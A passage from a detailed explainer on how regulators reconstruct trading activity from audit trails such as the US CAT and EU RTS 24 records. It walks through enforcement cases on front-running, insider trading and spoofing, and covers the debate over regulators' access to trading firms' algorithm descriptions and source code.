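These ranges overlap. If P's clock was 100 microseconds slow and Q's was 100 microseconds fast, then P sent its order at 200 and Q at 150, so Q was first. The records prove the order of events only if

recorded gap > P's tolerance + Q's tolerance = 100 + 100 = 200 microseconds.

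With a recorded gap of 250 microseconds, P would have been first even if both clocks had been off by the maximum permitted error. Adding the two clocks' permitted errors also gives the gap that other pairs of events must exceed for their order to be certain. The gap must be more than 100 milliseconds (50 + 50) for events at two US brokers, more than 50.1 milliseconds for events at a US broker and a US exchange, and more than two seconds for events at two EU firms that negotiate trades by telephone.

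These are worst cases, and most clocks are probably more accurate than the rules require. EU firms must be able to show how their clocks trace back to UTC and exactly where in their systems they apply the time stamp, and they must review this every year. An investigator may be able to use these documents to establish that a clock was only 10 microseconds out that day, and so order events that are too close together to order under the worst-case error.

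Finer time units help to order events recorded by a single clock, but they cannot correct for differences between clocks. The old EU standard required high-frequency firms to record time in units of one microsecond, as the version in the FCA's handbook shows. The new standard requires units of 0.1 microseconds but still permits a clock error of 100 microseconds, a thousand times the new unit.

A single clock is enough for many investigations. RTS 24 requires an exchange to timestamp nearly every event in an order's life using its matching system's clocks, and the sequence numbers separate events that share a timestamp. Coscia placed and cancelled each set of copper orders on one exchange, so clock differences between firms would not have hindered a reconstruction of what he did. Clock differences matter when a strategy runs across exchanges at high speed. An investigator may need to know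 whether a firm cancelled its orders on one exchange before or after it sold on another, and the two events may be only 50 microseconds apart.

### What blue sheets and OATS missed

US regulators had order and trade records long before the CAT, but each source was incomplete. One source is the blue sheet system, in which a regulator sends a request and the broker returns details of executed trades, including the customer's name, address and taxpayer number. The system is named after the colour of its original paper forms and has been electronic since the late 1980s.

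Blue sheets contain nothing about orders that did not execute. For the fund in the example, they would show two purchases, of 400 and 350 shares, but not the 250 shares that the fund cancelled or how the broker split the order. The omission would matter more if the trader were spoofing, because the regulator would see only a series of small, ordinary trades at slightly favourable prices, as with EU transaction reports.

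The Order Audit Trail System (OATS) recorded orders, but it received data only from FINRA's member firms. It grew out of a 1996 settlement that required FINRA's predecessor to build an audit trail for shares listed on Nasdaq, and it later expanded to all listed shares. According to FINRA's letter, OATS received no orders or trades from the exchanges themselves. It also lacked exchange quotes, options, and the orders that members placed for themselves as exchange market makers. In the example, OATS would have had the broker's records but not those of Exchange X or Exchange Y.

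FINRA filled part of the gap by obtaining the exchanges' data under separate agreements and converting it to a common form. Options had their own audit trail, also the result of a settlement, in 2000. Joining these sources was slow and prone to error. Two databases can be linked only if they have a common identifier, and according to the SEC these sources often had none, or had one that was not specific enough. If a trader manipulated a share price to profit on an option, the evidence would have been split between two systems.

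The 2010 Flash Crash exposed these weaknesses. To analyse that day in full, the SEC needed to reconstruct the order books, but it found that it could not do so accurately or completely from the existing data. This led to the 2012 rule that created the CAT. FINRA retired OATS in September 2021, once the CAT's data was reliable enough. Blue sheets are still in use, partly because the CAT no longer collects customers' names.

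### Following one customer across brokers

Suppose an investor has accounts with two brokers. She places large sell orders through the first to push a share's price down, buys at the lower price through the second, and then cancels the sell orders. The first broker sees a customer who changed her mind, and the second sees a small purchase. Only someone who knows that both accounts belong to the same person can see the whole scheme.

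The CAT makes this connection with a coded identifier, the CAT Customer ID. Each broker transforms the investor's social security number or individual taxpayer number into an interim code. It sends that code, not the number, to an isolated part of the CAT, which transforms it again into the final identifier. Both brokers start from the same number, so the investor has the same identifier in both sets of records. A regulator can retrieve all of her orders, at every broker and on every exchange, without learning who she is. To get her name, the regulator has to ask one of the brokers.

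The method is less reliable for foreign customers. Someone who opens one account with a passport and another with a national identity card may receive two identifiers, and the SEC acknowledges that this can hide the full extent of that person's trading.

EU exchanges record the client's actual identifier instead of a code. This is the legal entity identifier for a company and a national identifier, such as a tax or passport number, for a person. An authority that has obtained an exchange's records can therefore pick out a client who trades through several firms and immediately know who the client is. It can follow that client only across the exchanges whose records it has, whereas the US regulator can follow an anonymous customer across the whole market.

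### The missing reason

None of these records contains the reason for an order. RTS 24 comes closest, with fields that identify the person or algorithm behind the decision and flag orders sent as part of a market-making strategy. In the CAT example, record 8 shows that the fund cancelled 250 shares after 30 seconds. The record would be the same whether the fund found a better price elsewhere, ran short of cash, or never wanted the shares.

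A trading algorithm's reason for placing an order lies in its code and in the information it had when it acted. Investigators can recover some of that information by using the audit trail to rebuild the order book, which shows what the algorithm could have seen on the exchange at that moment. The rest, such as the firm's holdings, its forecasts or a trader's instructions, is in the firm's own systems, if the firm kept it. Without those records, investigators have to infer the reason from repeated behavior, as prosecutors did from the tiny share of Coscia's large orders that traded.

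### The EU's unfinished revision

The EU has changed Article 25 to make order data easier to obtain. The new version requires exchanges to keep the data in a machine-readable format using a common template, and it lets the national authority request the data "on an ongoing basis". The authority could then receive order data continuously from its exchanges, much as US regulators do. ESMA would help coordinate authorities' access.

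None of this applies until a revised RTS 24 takes effect. ESMA was supposed to submit a draft by 5 September 2025, but in June it announced in *Streamlining financial transaction reporting* (2025) that it would propose no changes to RTS 22 or RTS 24 for the time being, because it was reviewing financial reporting as a whole. The old version of Article 25 and the original RTS 24 remain in force in the meantime.

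The review ended in July 2026 with ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), which focuses mainly on cost. Firms often report the same transaction several times under separate EU laws on securities markets, derivatives and securities lending. ESMA recommends a single framework in which they would report it once. It estimates that the changes could save up to €1 billion a year, but they need new legislation, and the law firm CMS noted in *ESMA* (2026) that negotiations on the relevant laws were still under way.

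ESMA also proposes changes that would ease transaction reporting sooner. According to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*, firms that discover mistakes in their transaction reports would have to correct the past three years instead of five. National authorities would be discouraged from acting on errors in certain less important fields, and some transactions that matter little for detecting market abuse would no longer need to be reported. These changes concern completed trades and would not give authorities the continuous supply of order data planned under the new Article 25.

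## What analysis of trading records has detected

The best evidence that the CAT can expose wrongdoing is the case of Lawrence Billimek and Alan Williams. Billimek placed stock orders for an asset manager, and for about six years he told Williams, a retired trader, what he was about to buy or sell. In December 2022 the SEC (2022) charged both men with fraud over a front-running scheme that brought in more than $47 million. The SEC said its staff had analysed CAT data "to uncover" Williams's trading.

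### Billimek and Williams

Billimek worked for Nuveen, a unit of the pension company TIAA, whose orders were often large enough to move a share's price. He would text Williams that an order was coming. Williams took a position first, waited for the price to move and then closed the position, often within the hour. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) sets out one such round on 8 July 2022, in the shares of a Californian drinks company:

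| Time | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9:58–9:59 | Williams exchanges texts with a prepaid phone | Phone |
| 10:00–10:32 | Williams buys 69,000 shares | Trading |
| 10:19–10:33 | More texts | Phone |
| 10:35–10:43 | Nuveen's funds buy at least 64,343 shares | Trading |
| 10:43 | More texts | Phone |
| 10:43 | Williams sells his 69,000 shares | Trading |

Williams did the same thing twice more that day and made about $169,900 in all.

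Between September 2016 and August 2022, the SEC counted 1,697 combinations of stock and date on which Williams opened a position before the funds traded in the same direction and closed it afterwards. It put the odds of so much overlap arising by chance at less than one in a trillion. His win rate on the overlapping trades was 97%, weighted by money, so $900,000 in profitable trades and $100,000 in losing ones would count as 90%. Before the scheme began, his monthly rate had ranged from less than 20% to more than 70%. Williams did much worse without Billimek's help. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Former TIAA Trader Sentenced to Nearly 6 Years*, he made a net loss on the trades he held for longer than a day.

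The trading data could show that Williams knew what the funds were going to do, but not who had told him. Investigators used evidence from phones and bank accounts to identify his source. One prepaid phone sent 1,465 texts over five months, all but five of them to Williams. A second prepaid phone replaced it in April 2022 and that autumn was regularly in about the same place as Billimek's own phone. Williams had also transferred at least $540,000 to Billimek.

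Both men pleaded guilty in 2023. Billimek received nearly six years in prison, according to ThinkAdvisor (2025), and Williams, who had cooperated with prosecutors, received one year.

This case probably began with the CAT. Bloomberg Law's *Insider Trader Gets Jail as SEC Reviews Tool That Caught Him* (2025) describes the case as flagged by the CAT, but the SEC's wording does not settle the question, because investigators can also "uncover" a scheme after a tip. Brokers began reporting orders to the CAT only in June 2020, almost four years into the scheme, so the SEC must have taken the earlier trades from other records.

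### Front-running cases without the CAT

The SEC had already caught front-runners by analysing older data. Sergei Polevikov was a quantitative analyst at two asset managers and could see their orders in real time. From January 2014 to October 2019 he traded ahead of them nearly 3,000 times, using an account in the name of his wife, who has a different surname. His small, steady profits totalled at least $8.5 million. The SEC (2021) says the investigation originated in its Analysis and Detection Center, the part of its Market Abuse Unit that searches data for suspicious patterns. Polevikov stopped eight months before brokers began reporting to the CAT, so the center cannot have found his orders there.

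Sean Wygovsky's case is less clear, because the SEC (2021) credits "sophisticated data analytics tools" but names neither the Center nor the CAT. Wygovsky, a trader at a Canadian asset manager, used relatives' accounts to trade ahead of its clients more than 600 times from about January 2015 to at least April 2021, and made more than $3.6 million. Brokers were reporting to the CAT during only the last ten months of his trading. Federal prosecutors in New York brought criminal charges against both Polevikov and Wygovsky on the same days the SEC announced its own charges.

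Reuters' *Here's How the SEC Is Using Big Data to Catch Insider Trading* (2016) explains how the Center, which the SEC formed in 2010, worked before the CAT. By 2016 the Center had about ten billion rows of blue-sheet data. Its analysts used a program called Artemis to look for people who repeatedly bought shares ahead of corporate news. One was Gary Pusey, a plumber who had traded ahead of at least ten deals on which Barclays advised. His friend worked at the bank, and both men pleaded guilty.

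The Center had only the data that the SEC had collected in earlier investigations. If nobody had asked a broker about a particular stock or period, a front-runner could be missing from the database. The CAT's coverage doesn't depend on such earlier requests.

Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group that wants the SEC to keep the CAT, says the SEC has identified misconduct it could not have uncovered without the CAT. Its first example is the case of Billimek and Williams. Polevikov's case is a good reason to doubt that claim, since he ran much the same kind of scheme and the SEC caught him with older data. The CAT may well have made the search quicker and wider.

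Another of the group's examples is an insider trading case against Justin Chen and Jun Zhen. They worked for a company that helps other companies file documents with the SEC, and traded on what they read there at least 13 times, for more than $2 million. The SEC's *Justin Chen; Jun Zhen* says the investigation began in the Market Abuse Unit, which used CAT data to analyse their "suspicious trading activity". That wording does not make clear whether the unit already suspected the trades before it looked at the CAT data. A judge later sentenced Chen to 27 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Employee of Securities Filing Agent Sentenced to 27 Months in Prison*.

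### Why repetition makes abuse visible

All of these people repeatedly traded on inside information. One well-timed trade is not evidence of insider trading, but luck becomes a much less plausible explanation as such trades add up.

Suppose a million accounts each make five random trades, with an even chance of a profit on each trade. The chance that a given account profits on all five is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so about 31,250 accounts will have a perfect record by luck alone, far too many to investigate.

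Now suppose each account makes 100 trades. The chance that a given account wins at least 90 of them is the number of ways to win 90, 91 and so on up to 100, divided by the number of all possible outcomes:

P(90 or more wins) = [C(100,90) + C(100,91) + … + C(100,100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷

Here C(100,90) is the number of ways to choose which 90 trades win. The chance that at least one of a million accounts does this well is about 1 in 65 billion, so the owner of such an account was almost certainly not guessing at even odds.

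That conclusion falls short of guilt because it rests on two assumptions that often fail in real trading. The first is that an honest trader is as likely to win a trade as to lose it. Some lawful strategies make a small profit most of the time and occasionally take a large loss. If an honest trader's strategy wins 80% of the time, the chance of winning 90 or more trades out of 100 is about 0.6%. Among a million such traders, roughly 5,700 would win that many.

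The second assumption is that the trades are independent. Someone who buys shares in 100 technology companies on the morning of a big rally may win on nearly all of them, but those wins amount to one good bet because they all depend on the same rally.

Analysts therefore need more evidence of unlawful trading than a high win rate. In Williams's case, the SEC compared his results before and after September 2016, and compared his trades with the funds' trades. The second comparison is stronger evidence, because a trader with a lawful strategy that wins 97% of the time would have no obvious reason to keep trading just before one particular asset manager. Williams could have hidden his high win rate by deliberately making some losing trades, but his other trades would still have overlapped with the funds'.

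Searching for overlaps means checking far more pairs, and short records then produce mostly false alarms. If an analyst compares a million accounts with 1,000 institutions, there are a billion pairs. If each comparison has an even chance of matching, about 31 million of those pairs would show five matches out of five by chance. Long records can still be useful in a search this large, because the expected number of pairs with 90 or more chance matches out of 100 is only about 0.000000015.

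Analysts can sometimes catch a person who trades only once if a public event narrows the search. A man named Wong bought 10,000 shares of NeoPhotonics a week before another company announced it was buying the firm, and made $62,500. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Insider Trading & Disclosure Updates* reports that his case began in the Analysis and Detection Center. A takeover announcement gives analysts a company and a date, so they can list the well-timed buyers and look for connections to the deal. Wong had a close friend who was working on it. Front-running usually involves no such event, so analysts have to find the pattern in the trading itself.

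### Spoofing through several brokers

The clearest example of a case that began with order data is a small one against Zachary Stevenson of Florida. From April 2022 to January 2024, he bought or sold thinly traded shares and then placed orders he did not intend to fill, to move the price in his favour. He closed his position at a profit and cancelled the orders. The SEC (2024) says that the case originated in the Analysis and Detection Center and that its staff used CAT records to uncover the scheme. Stevenson settled without admitting or denying the findings. He gave up his $381,718 in profits, with interest, and paid a $150,000 penalty.

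The older blue sheet data would have been much less useful here because it leaves out cancelled orders. Stevenson also sometimes spread his trading across several brokers, as other spoofers have done since.

The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) against Frank Cerisano, a former owner of a trading firm in Las Vegas, alleges that he was spoofing through a single account in February 2021 and that his broker noticed within a day. A compliance officer sent him a definition of spoofing and a breakdown of his own orders. After further incidents, the broker closed the account. Cerisano then opened accounts elsewhere, usually placing the deceptive orders through one broker and the real ones through another.

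One evening in January 2025, after regular trading hours, the best bid for an exchange-traded fund was $61.58 and the best ask was $62.04. Cerisano entered nine sell orders at falling prices through one broker, which brought the ask down to $61.65. He then bought 15,700 shares through another broker at an average of $61.67. He reversed the process by raising the bid to $61.87 with ten buy orders and selling the shares at an average of $61.85. The scheme took about eleven minutes and earned him roughly $2,884, and neither broker saw both halves of it.

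Cerisano made about $1.1 million this way over four years. In August 2026, the SEC announced a settlement under which he would repay the money with interest and pay a penalty of about $335,000 (SEC, *Frank M. Cerisano Jr*, 2026). He did not admit the allegations.

The SEC (2026) described a similar scheme in June 2026. Mingran Wang, a Californian day trader, spoofed more than 150 securities over three years, placing the false orders through one brokerage firm and the real ones through another. He made more than $1.3 million and also faces criminal charges.

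The CAT's customer identifier gives one person the same code at every broker, so it should be very good at exposing this kind of scheme. The SEC does not say that the identifier was used against Cerisano or Wang. In both announcements, the SEC thanks FINRA, which runs surveillance on CAT data, but does not say whether FINRA found the trading or helped later.

The identifier doesn't identify the trader when somebody trades in another person's name. Polevikov used his wife's account and Wygovsky used his relatives'. In SEC's *Artur Khachatryan* (2025), the agency accused Khachatryan of a $373,885 spoofing scheme. He opened accounts in other people's names after several brokers had restricted or closed his own. In such cases, analysts have to connect the accounts by the timing of their orders or with evidence from outside the audit trail.

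FINRA told the SEC in June 2026 that the CAT has "undoubtedly strengthened" the detection of fraud, insider trading and manipulation. It gave no figures, such as the number of cases the CAT started or how many more FINRA finds now than it did with its older system. FINRA did say that the customer identifier has helped it find coordinated trading through accounts at different brokers that had no other apparent connection in the data. The identifier has also helped it establish that some suspicious-looking trading was innocent, so it could drop the matter without sending questions to the firms. Both benefits are plausible, and Cerisano's scheme shows why the first would matter. But FINRA is a heavy user of the CAT and owns the company that operates it, so its claim would be more persuasive with figures.

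A regulator can also run this kind of surveillance without a database as large as the CAT. The FCA collects order-book data from the main British share-trading venues and searches it for signs of abuse. In December 2020 it fined Corrado Abbattista, the chief investment officer of a hedge fund, £100,000 for spoofing and banned him from the industry. The FCA said its own surveillance had identified the trading.

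### Manipulation by algorithm

All of these cases involve people who exploited private information or entered deceptive orders. The SEC does not mention, in any of the announcements in which it credits the CAT, a trading algorithm that manipulated the market. Even Cerisano's eleven minutes were much longer than the roughly two-thirds of a second that Michael Coscia's program took to complete a full cycle of spoofing.

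No publicly known case of algorithmic manipulation appears to have begun with the CAT. This may be partly because the CAT is new and investigations are slow. Another reason is that it excludes futures, which Coscia and several other well-known spoofers traded. Algorithmic manipulation also happens in shares. In 2014, years before the CAT existed, the SEC fined a high-frequency trading firm, Athena Capital Research, $1 million for using an algorithm to manipulate closing prices.

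The SEC may also have found such cases without saying so. Its announcements describe how a scheme worked but often omit whether a person or a program entered the orders, because the law on manipulation is the same for both.

### The Flash Crash and Navinder Sarao

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which led to the CAT, shows how long an investigation can take when the data is scattered. According to Better Markets, nearly $1 trillion of market value temporarily vanished, and some shares traded at $1 while others traded at more than $100,000.

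The SEC and the CFTC published their reconstruction on 30 September, nearly five months later. They found that an asset manager's algorithm had helped set off the fall. It was selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate tied to recent trading volume and regardless of price. As other traders sold to one another, volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster.

The report did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded the same futures from his parents' house in west London. Sarao used a program that kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them as the price changed, so that they were unlikely to execute. US authorities later said that on the day of the crash these orders were worth roughly $170 million to $200 million and made up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the book. The authorities did not announce charges against him until April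 2015.

A whistleblower gave the CFTC the lead. According to the whistleblower's lawyers, their client was a trader who had independently studied that day's market data and noticed the pattern of orders. Data analysis therefore did catch Sarao, but an outsider did it. The regulators had access to the exchange's order records all along, but they had been looking for the cause of a crash. Someone searching for that would naturally start with the largest sales and might pay little attention to orders that never traded.

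Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing and agreed to give up about $12.9 million. He cooperated with prosecutors, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. Researchers still disagree about whether his orders contributed much to the crash.

The CAT would make it much faster to reconstruct what happened to share prices in another Flash Crash, but it would not help find a trader like Sarao, who traded only futures, which the CAT does not cover.

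### Jane Street in India

In July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating an index of Indian bank shares. SEBI alleged that on certain days the firm bought large amounts of the banks' shares and futures in the morning, which pushed the index up, while building a much larger options position that would gain if the index fell. It said the firm then sold the shares and futures later in the day. On 17 January 2024, by SEBI's calculation, Jane Street lost about 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made about 7.3 billion on the options.

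SEBI ordered Jane Street to hand over 48.4 billion rupees, or about $570 million, while the investigation continued. The firm deposited the money and appealed. It denies manipulation and says it was trading on price differences between the options and the underlying shares, which is an ordinary and lawful strategy.

SEBI said in its order that it began examining Jane Street's trading after press reports about a lawsuit. In April 2024 Jane Street had sued a rival, Millennium Management, and two former employees in New York, accusing them of stealing a valuable trading strategy. It emerged in court that the strategy involved Indian options and had earned about $1 billion in 2023.

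SEBI then worked through the records of Jane Street's trading in shares, futures and options, day by day and minute by minute, and these records are the core of its case. They had existed since the trades took place, and Jane Street was one of the largest participants in the market. SEBI had the data it needed but apparently did not use it to investigate this question until after a lawsuit on another continent had raised it.

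### How much goes undetected

Traders sometimes push a share's closing price up or down, often because a fund's reported performance or a bonus depends on it. In *Stock Price Manipulation* (2014), Carole Comerton-Forde and Tālis Putniņš estimated that about 1% of closing prices are manipulated this way and that authorities detect and prosecute only a small fraction of these cases. In a market with 1,000 stocks and 250 trading days a year, 1% would be 2,500 manipulated closing prices a year.

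Prosecuted cases are not a random sample, because careless manipulators get caught more often than careful ones. The study therefore used a model that jointly estimates the chance that somebody manipulated a price and the chance that an authority noticed. The result depends heavily on how well the model separates the two, and the study had little direct evidence on undetected manipulation. The estimate also concerns closing prices in the years before the CAT, so it cannot simply be applied to spoofing today. Still, prosecutions would account for most of the manipulation only if the true figure were far lower than 1%.

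The evidence on how cases begin is slightly better. Reuters reported in 2016 that the Analysis and Detection Center had started nine insider trading cases since 2014, around 7% of the SEC's total, which implies roughly 130 cases altogether. Cases more often began with referrals from FINRA or tips from informants. The 7% figure understates the importance of data analysis, because FINRA finds many of its leads by analysing trading records.

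The share may well be higher now that the SEC has the CAT. Freshfields' *From Patterns to Proof* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues that the SEC is moving towards cases built on data analytics and pattern recognition. Its example is an action in May 2026 against 21 people accused of trading on information taken from law firms. But the SEC can build a case on data after an informant has started it, so the argument concerns how the SEC proves cases as much as how it detects them. The SEC could show more directly whether the share has risen by publishing how many cases each year began with a tip, a referral or its own analysis, and which of the last group began with CAT data.

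## Strategy descriptions and source code

An order record can show that a program cancelled an order for 250 shares, but not why. To find out, a regulator can ask the firm to describe its program or read the program itself. A description is quick to read, but it contains only what the firm believes and chooses to write down. The source code, the human-readable text of the program, is much closer to what ran, and trading firms have fought harder to keep it from regulators.

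### From a yearly duty to a request

Article 17(2) of the European Commission's October 2011 draft of MiFID II required every algorithmic trading firm to send its home authority a description of its strategies, limits, controls and testing at least once a year. The final law dropped the yearly duty and instead lets the authority request this information.

The UK government commissioned Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, to review the draft. *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems* (Cliff, 2011) recommended deleting the clause. One of his main complaints was that the drafters had not worked out what a description is.

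His first example is someone who says that 15 × 16 is 240. This describes a computation, but not how the person did it. They may have added 15 × 10 to 15 × 6, remembered the answer from school, or used a pocket calculator. If they used a calculator, a full account would have to include how it works.

Software adds a level in between, the sequence of steps. Cliff's example is a program that calculates an average:

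| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Computation | The sum of n numbers, divided by n |
| Steps, version A | Divide each number by n, then add up the results |
| Steps, version B | Add up the numbers, then divide the total by n |
| Implementation | The program text in a particular language, with the ready-made code, software tools and hardware it depends on |

Suppose the numbers are the share prices 10, 12, 14 and 16. Both versions give the same answer, since version A computes 2.5 + 3 + 3.5 + 4 = 13 and version B computes 52 ÷ 4 = 13. Version A takes seven operations and version B takes four. For n prices, the counts are 2n − 1 and n.

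The two versions may give different results once somebody writes the code. If the programmer uses whole-number division, which discards fractions, version B still gives 13 but version A gives 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 12. Suppose the firm's strategy is to buy whenever the price is below the average, and the price is 12.50. The program using version B buys and the one using version A does not, although "buys below the average price" accurately describes both.

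People make mistakes when they turn an idea into steps or steps into code, so Cliff thought that only the implementation shows what a firm's machines are running, which may differ from what the firm believes and describes at the two higher levels. But the implementation is the hardest level to read. Programmers sometimes deliberately write obscure code when they expect unwelcome readers, and some firms wire their strategies directly into programmable chips for speed, which leaves a circuit diagram that few people can follow. Cliff concluded that a regulator would need all three levels.

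### What a regulator would do with the descriptions

The cheapest arrangement would be for firms to send the regulator copies of their internal documents, which the regulator would file unread. Cliff noted that this would cost very little but achieve nothing.

Checking the documents would require staff who understood many programming languages and house styles. The regulator could shift that cost to the firms by demanding descriptions as exact as those in a patent, or by making them use formal methods, in which software checks a mathematical model of a program against its requirements. Engineers use these methods for aircraft and nuclear plants, but Cliff knew of no trading firm that used them.

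Yearly descriptions would also go out of date. In his example, a firm describes algorithm A1 on 1 January and replaces it with A2 the next day, so the regulator knows nothing about A2 for a year. If the firm switches to A3 on 31 December, the regulator never learns that A2 existed. Requiring a new description after every change would solve this problem but overwhelm the regulator with paperwork, because firms alter some programs daily or hourly and others adapt by themselves.

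Cliff based his cost estimate on a more ambitious reading of the draft, as an attempt to keep the whole market orderly. A crash can come from the interaction of many legitimate programs, so to predict the effect of one new algorithm, the regulator would have to simulate it alongside all the others and the remaining human traders. He compared this to running a national weather service. Each country would spend several hundred million euros to set up the simulation and then about as much each year as the UK's Met Office, whose budget was over £150 million. The total for the EU would be close to €1 billion a year.

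That is an analogy, not a cost estimate, and it applies only if the regulator wants to forecast the market. Cliff considered letting authorities request descriptions only when they needed them, which is roughly what the final law does. He objected that after a crash they would need descriptions of every program in the market. That may be true, but an investigator who suspects one firm of spoofing may need to understand only one program. Cliff left deliberate abuse largely to existing criminal law, so he hardly considered the case in which a description would take the least work to use.

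### What authorities did with self-assessments

RTS 6, the EU technical standard for algorithmic trading firms, also requires a yearly self-assessment. Firms must review their algorithms, governance, plans for system failures and overall compliance with Article 17, and record the results in a validation report.

In 2020, ESMA found that only a minority of national authorities asked to see these assessments. Those that did found them useful but hard to compare, because firms could use any format and gave very different amounts of detail. The following year, ESMA recommended that firms do the assessment every two years and always send it to their national authority. It decided against a common template because it thought one would be too rigid for firms that differed so much in sophistication.

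The recommendation had not taken effect by April 2026. *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), from the Dutch markets authority AFM, still describes the assessment as annual and announces that AFM will request validation reports from "a number of" firms and banks in the third quarter.

Cliff had expected the draft to leave regulators with either outdated descriptions or a flood of updates. Under the final law, most authorities avoided both by not asking for the documents. The Dutch and British authorities are exceptions. The Dutch authority, the AFM, analysed the self-assessments of twenty trading firms in 2019. In a second project, it followed up on the documents with an average of five interviews at each of a few firms. Most firms' assessments had improved substantially, but the AFM found that firms disagreed about what counts as a single algorithm and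 how to test whether an algorithm contributes to disorderly trading. Some only checked that the exchange processed their messages properly.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten British firms. Some had left parts of RTS 6 out of their assessments. At some firms, compliance staff did not know enough about the algorithms to challenge the traders, and some firms that used other companies' algorithms had a poor understanding of how those were developed. Many firms, though, kept a detailed inventory of each algorithm's intended behaviour, its owner and the markets it traded on. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and, where appropriate, made firms formally attest to their progress.

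Cliff had not considered that an authority could use the documents to check, by sampling firms, whether they understand and control their own programs. This requires a few knowledgeable staff and no simulation of the market. Neither the AFM nor the FCA mentions an abuse case that began with a self-assessment, which is unsurprising because a spoofer is unlikely to describe the scheme to the regulator. The documents could still be useful later. If a firm has told its regulator that a program makes markets, but the order records show the program cancelling nearly all its orders on one side, the firm will have to explain the discrepancy.

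### Regulation AT

In December 2015, the CFTC proposed direct access to the source code of trading algorithms. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), known as Regulation AT, was mainly a set of risk controls for firms, brokers and exchanges. It followed the Flash Crash and the 2012 failure of Knight Capital's trading software, which cost that firm more than $460 million. The commissioners approved the proposal unanimously.

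The most prominent provision would require each automated trading firm to keep a repository of all its source code, including a history of material changes and the reasons for them. The firm would have to make the repository available on request to any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department. According to WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015), the CFTC could previously obtain code only in more limited circumstances, and firms often negotiated the conditions. LexBlog explains that the proposal put these requirements under the CFTC's ordinary rule on books and records, so firms would have to produce code as promptly as any other record the rule covers.

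The industry replied that source code is a trade secret and not comparable to a ledger. The Mercatus Center, a research centre, warned in its comment letter *The Potential Effects of Reg AT* that unlimited inspection would expose trading firms' most important asset and make them less willing to cooperate with the CFTC.

In November 2016, the CFTC issued a revised proposal. Staff would now need a majority vote of the commissioners before demanding code, through a procedure known as a special call. The main differences are:

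| | Subpoena | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners must vote | Yes | No | Yes |
| Firm can contest the demand through the subpoena process | Yes | No | No |
| Firm must already have kept old code | Not because of the subpoena | Yes | Yes |

The revision did not satisfy J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who became the agency's chairman the following year. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016), he pointed out that the CFTC could already get code with a subpoena. A subpoena lets the code's owner challenge the scope, timing and manner of the demand, and Giancarlo thought that removing this opportunity could violate the constitutional rights to due process and to protection from unreasonable searches. The revision did not stop the market oversight staff from passing code to the enforcement division, which could then avoid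 subpoenas altogether.

He also doubted that the CFTC could keep the code safe. Hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency, and a former employee of the main bank regulator had left with thousands of files on two thumb drives and later could not find the drives. In the revision, the CFTC did not promise to read code only at the firm's premises or on computers without an internet connection, or to return it afterwards.

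The CFTC argued that it needed to examine code during ordinary market oversight, for example after a disruption, and not only when it suspected misconduct. Speed was a good argument for the 2015 version but a weak one for the 2016 version because, as Giancarlo noted, a special call and a subpoena would both need a vote.

The need to preserve old code is a better argument. Suppose a firm's program disrupts the market in March, the firm rewrites it in April and the subpoena arrives in June. If nobody kept the March version, the subpoena can't recover it. The CFTC could have required firms to keep every version of their code, with a history of changes, and still sought access only by subpoena. That would have protected the evidence and left firms their right to object, though they would still have complained about the cost. Keeping the code on firms' own computers would also have reduced the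 risk of someone stealing it from the government.

### The withdrawal

The CFTC never adopted either version, so no court ruled on the constitutional objection. On 25 June 2020 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to withdraw both. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the CFTC also rejected any policy of compelling firms to hand over code without a subpoena. Chairman Heath Tarbert called the code provision the most problematic part of the proposal and argued that its fixed list of risk controls would have written the technology of 2015 into law. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who also voted to withdraw, called the demand for code overreach and probably unconstitutional.

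The two dissenters, Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz, objected that the majority was discarding Regulation AT's risk controls along with its provision for access to code without a subpoena. Neither defended that provision, and Berkovitz conceded that parts of the regulation "may have been a bridge too far". Behnam cited an episode in autumn 2019 when the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures, a contract on interest rates, reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange responded by raising penalties and cutting off repeat offenders, but Behnam thought mandatory limits on messages could well have prevented the problem.

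At the same meeting the commissioners voted 4 to 1 to propose three principles instead, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. They must apply risk controls to electronic orders before those orders can trade, and they must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The CFTC adopted the principles in December 2020.

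Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* notes that the principles bind only the exchanges, which the CFTC believed were already dealing with most of these risks. Behnam observed that the new rules were three sentences long, compared with more than six pages for Regulation AT's. The new rules don't mention source code, so the duty to preserve it disappeared along with the demand to inspect it.

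### Source code in trade agreements

Giancarlo had also warned that foreign governments would copy the CFTC. China had already tried to obtain the code of US technology companies, and the United States had objected.

The United States, Mexico and Canada have since limited such demands by treaty. Article 19.16 of their trade agreement, which took effect on 1 July 2020, bars each country from requiring access to source code owned by a person from either of the others as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code. The agreement defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps, which is similar to Cliff's middle level.

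An exception lets regulators and courts order a company to preserve its code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure. A Canadian regulator that suspected an American firm's algorithm of spoofing could still demand the code. A rule that made every foreign firm deposit its code in advance would be harder to defend, because of the word "specific". Regulation AT falls in between, since firms would have kept the code themselves until somebody asked for it.

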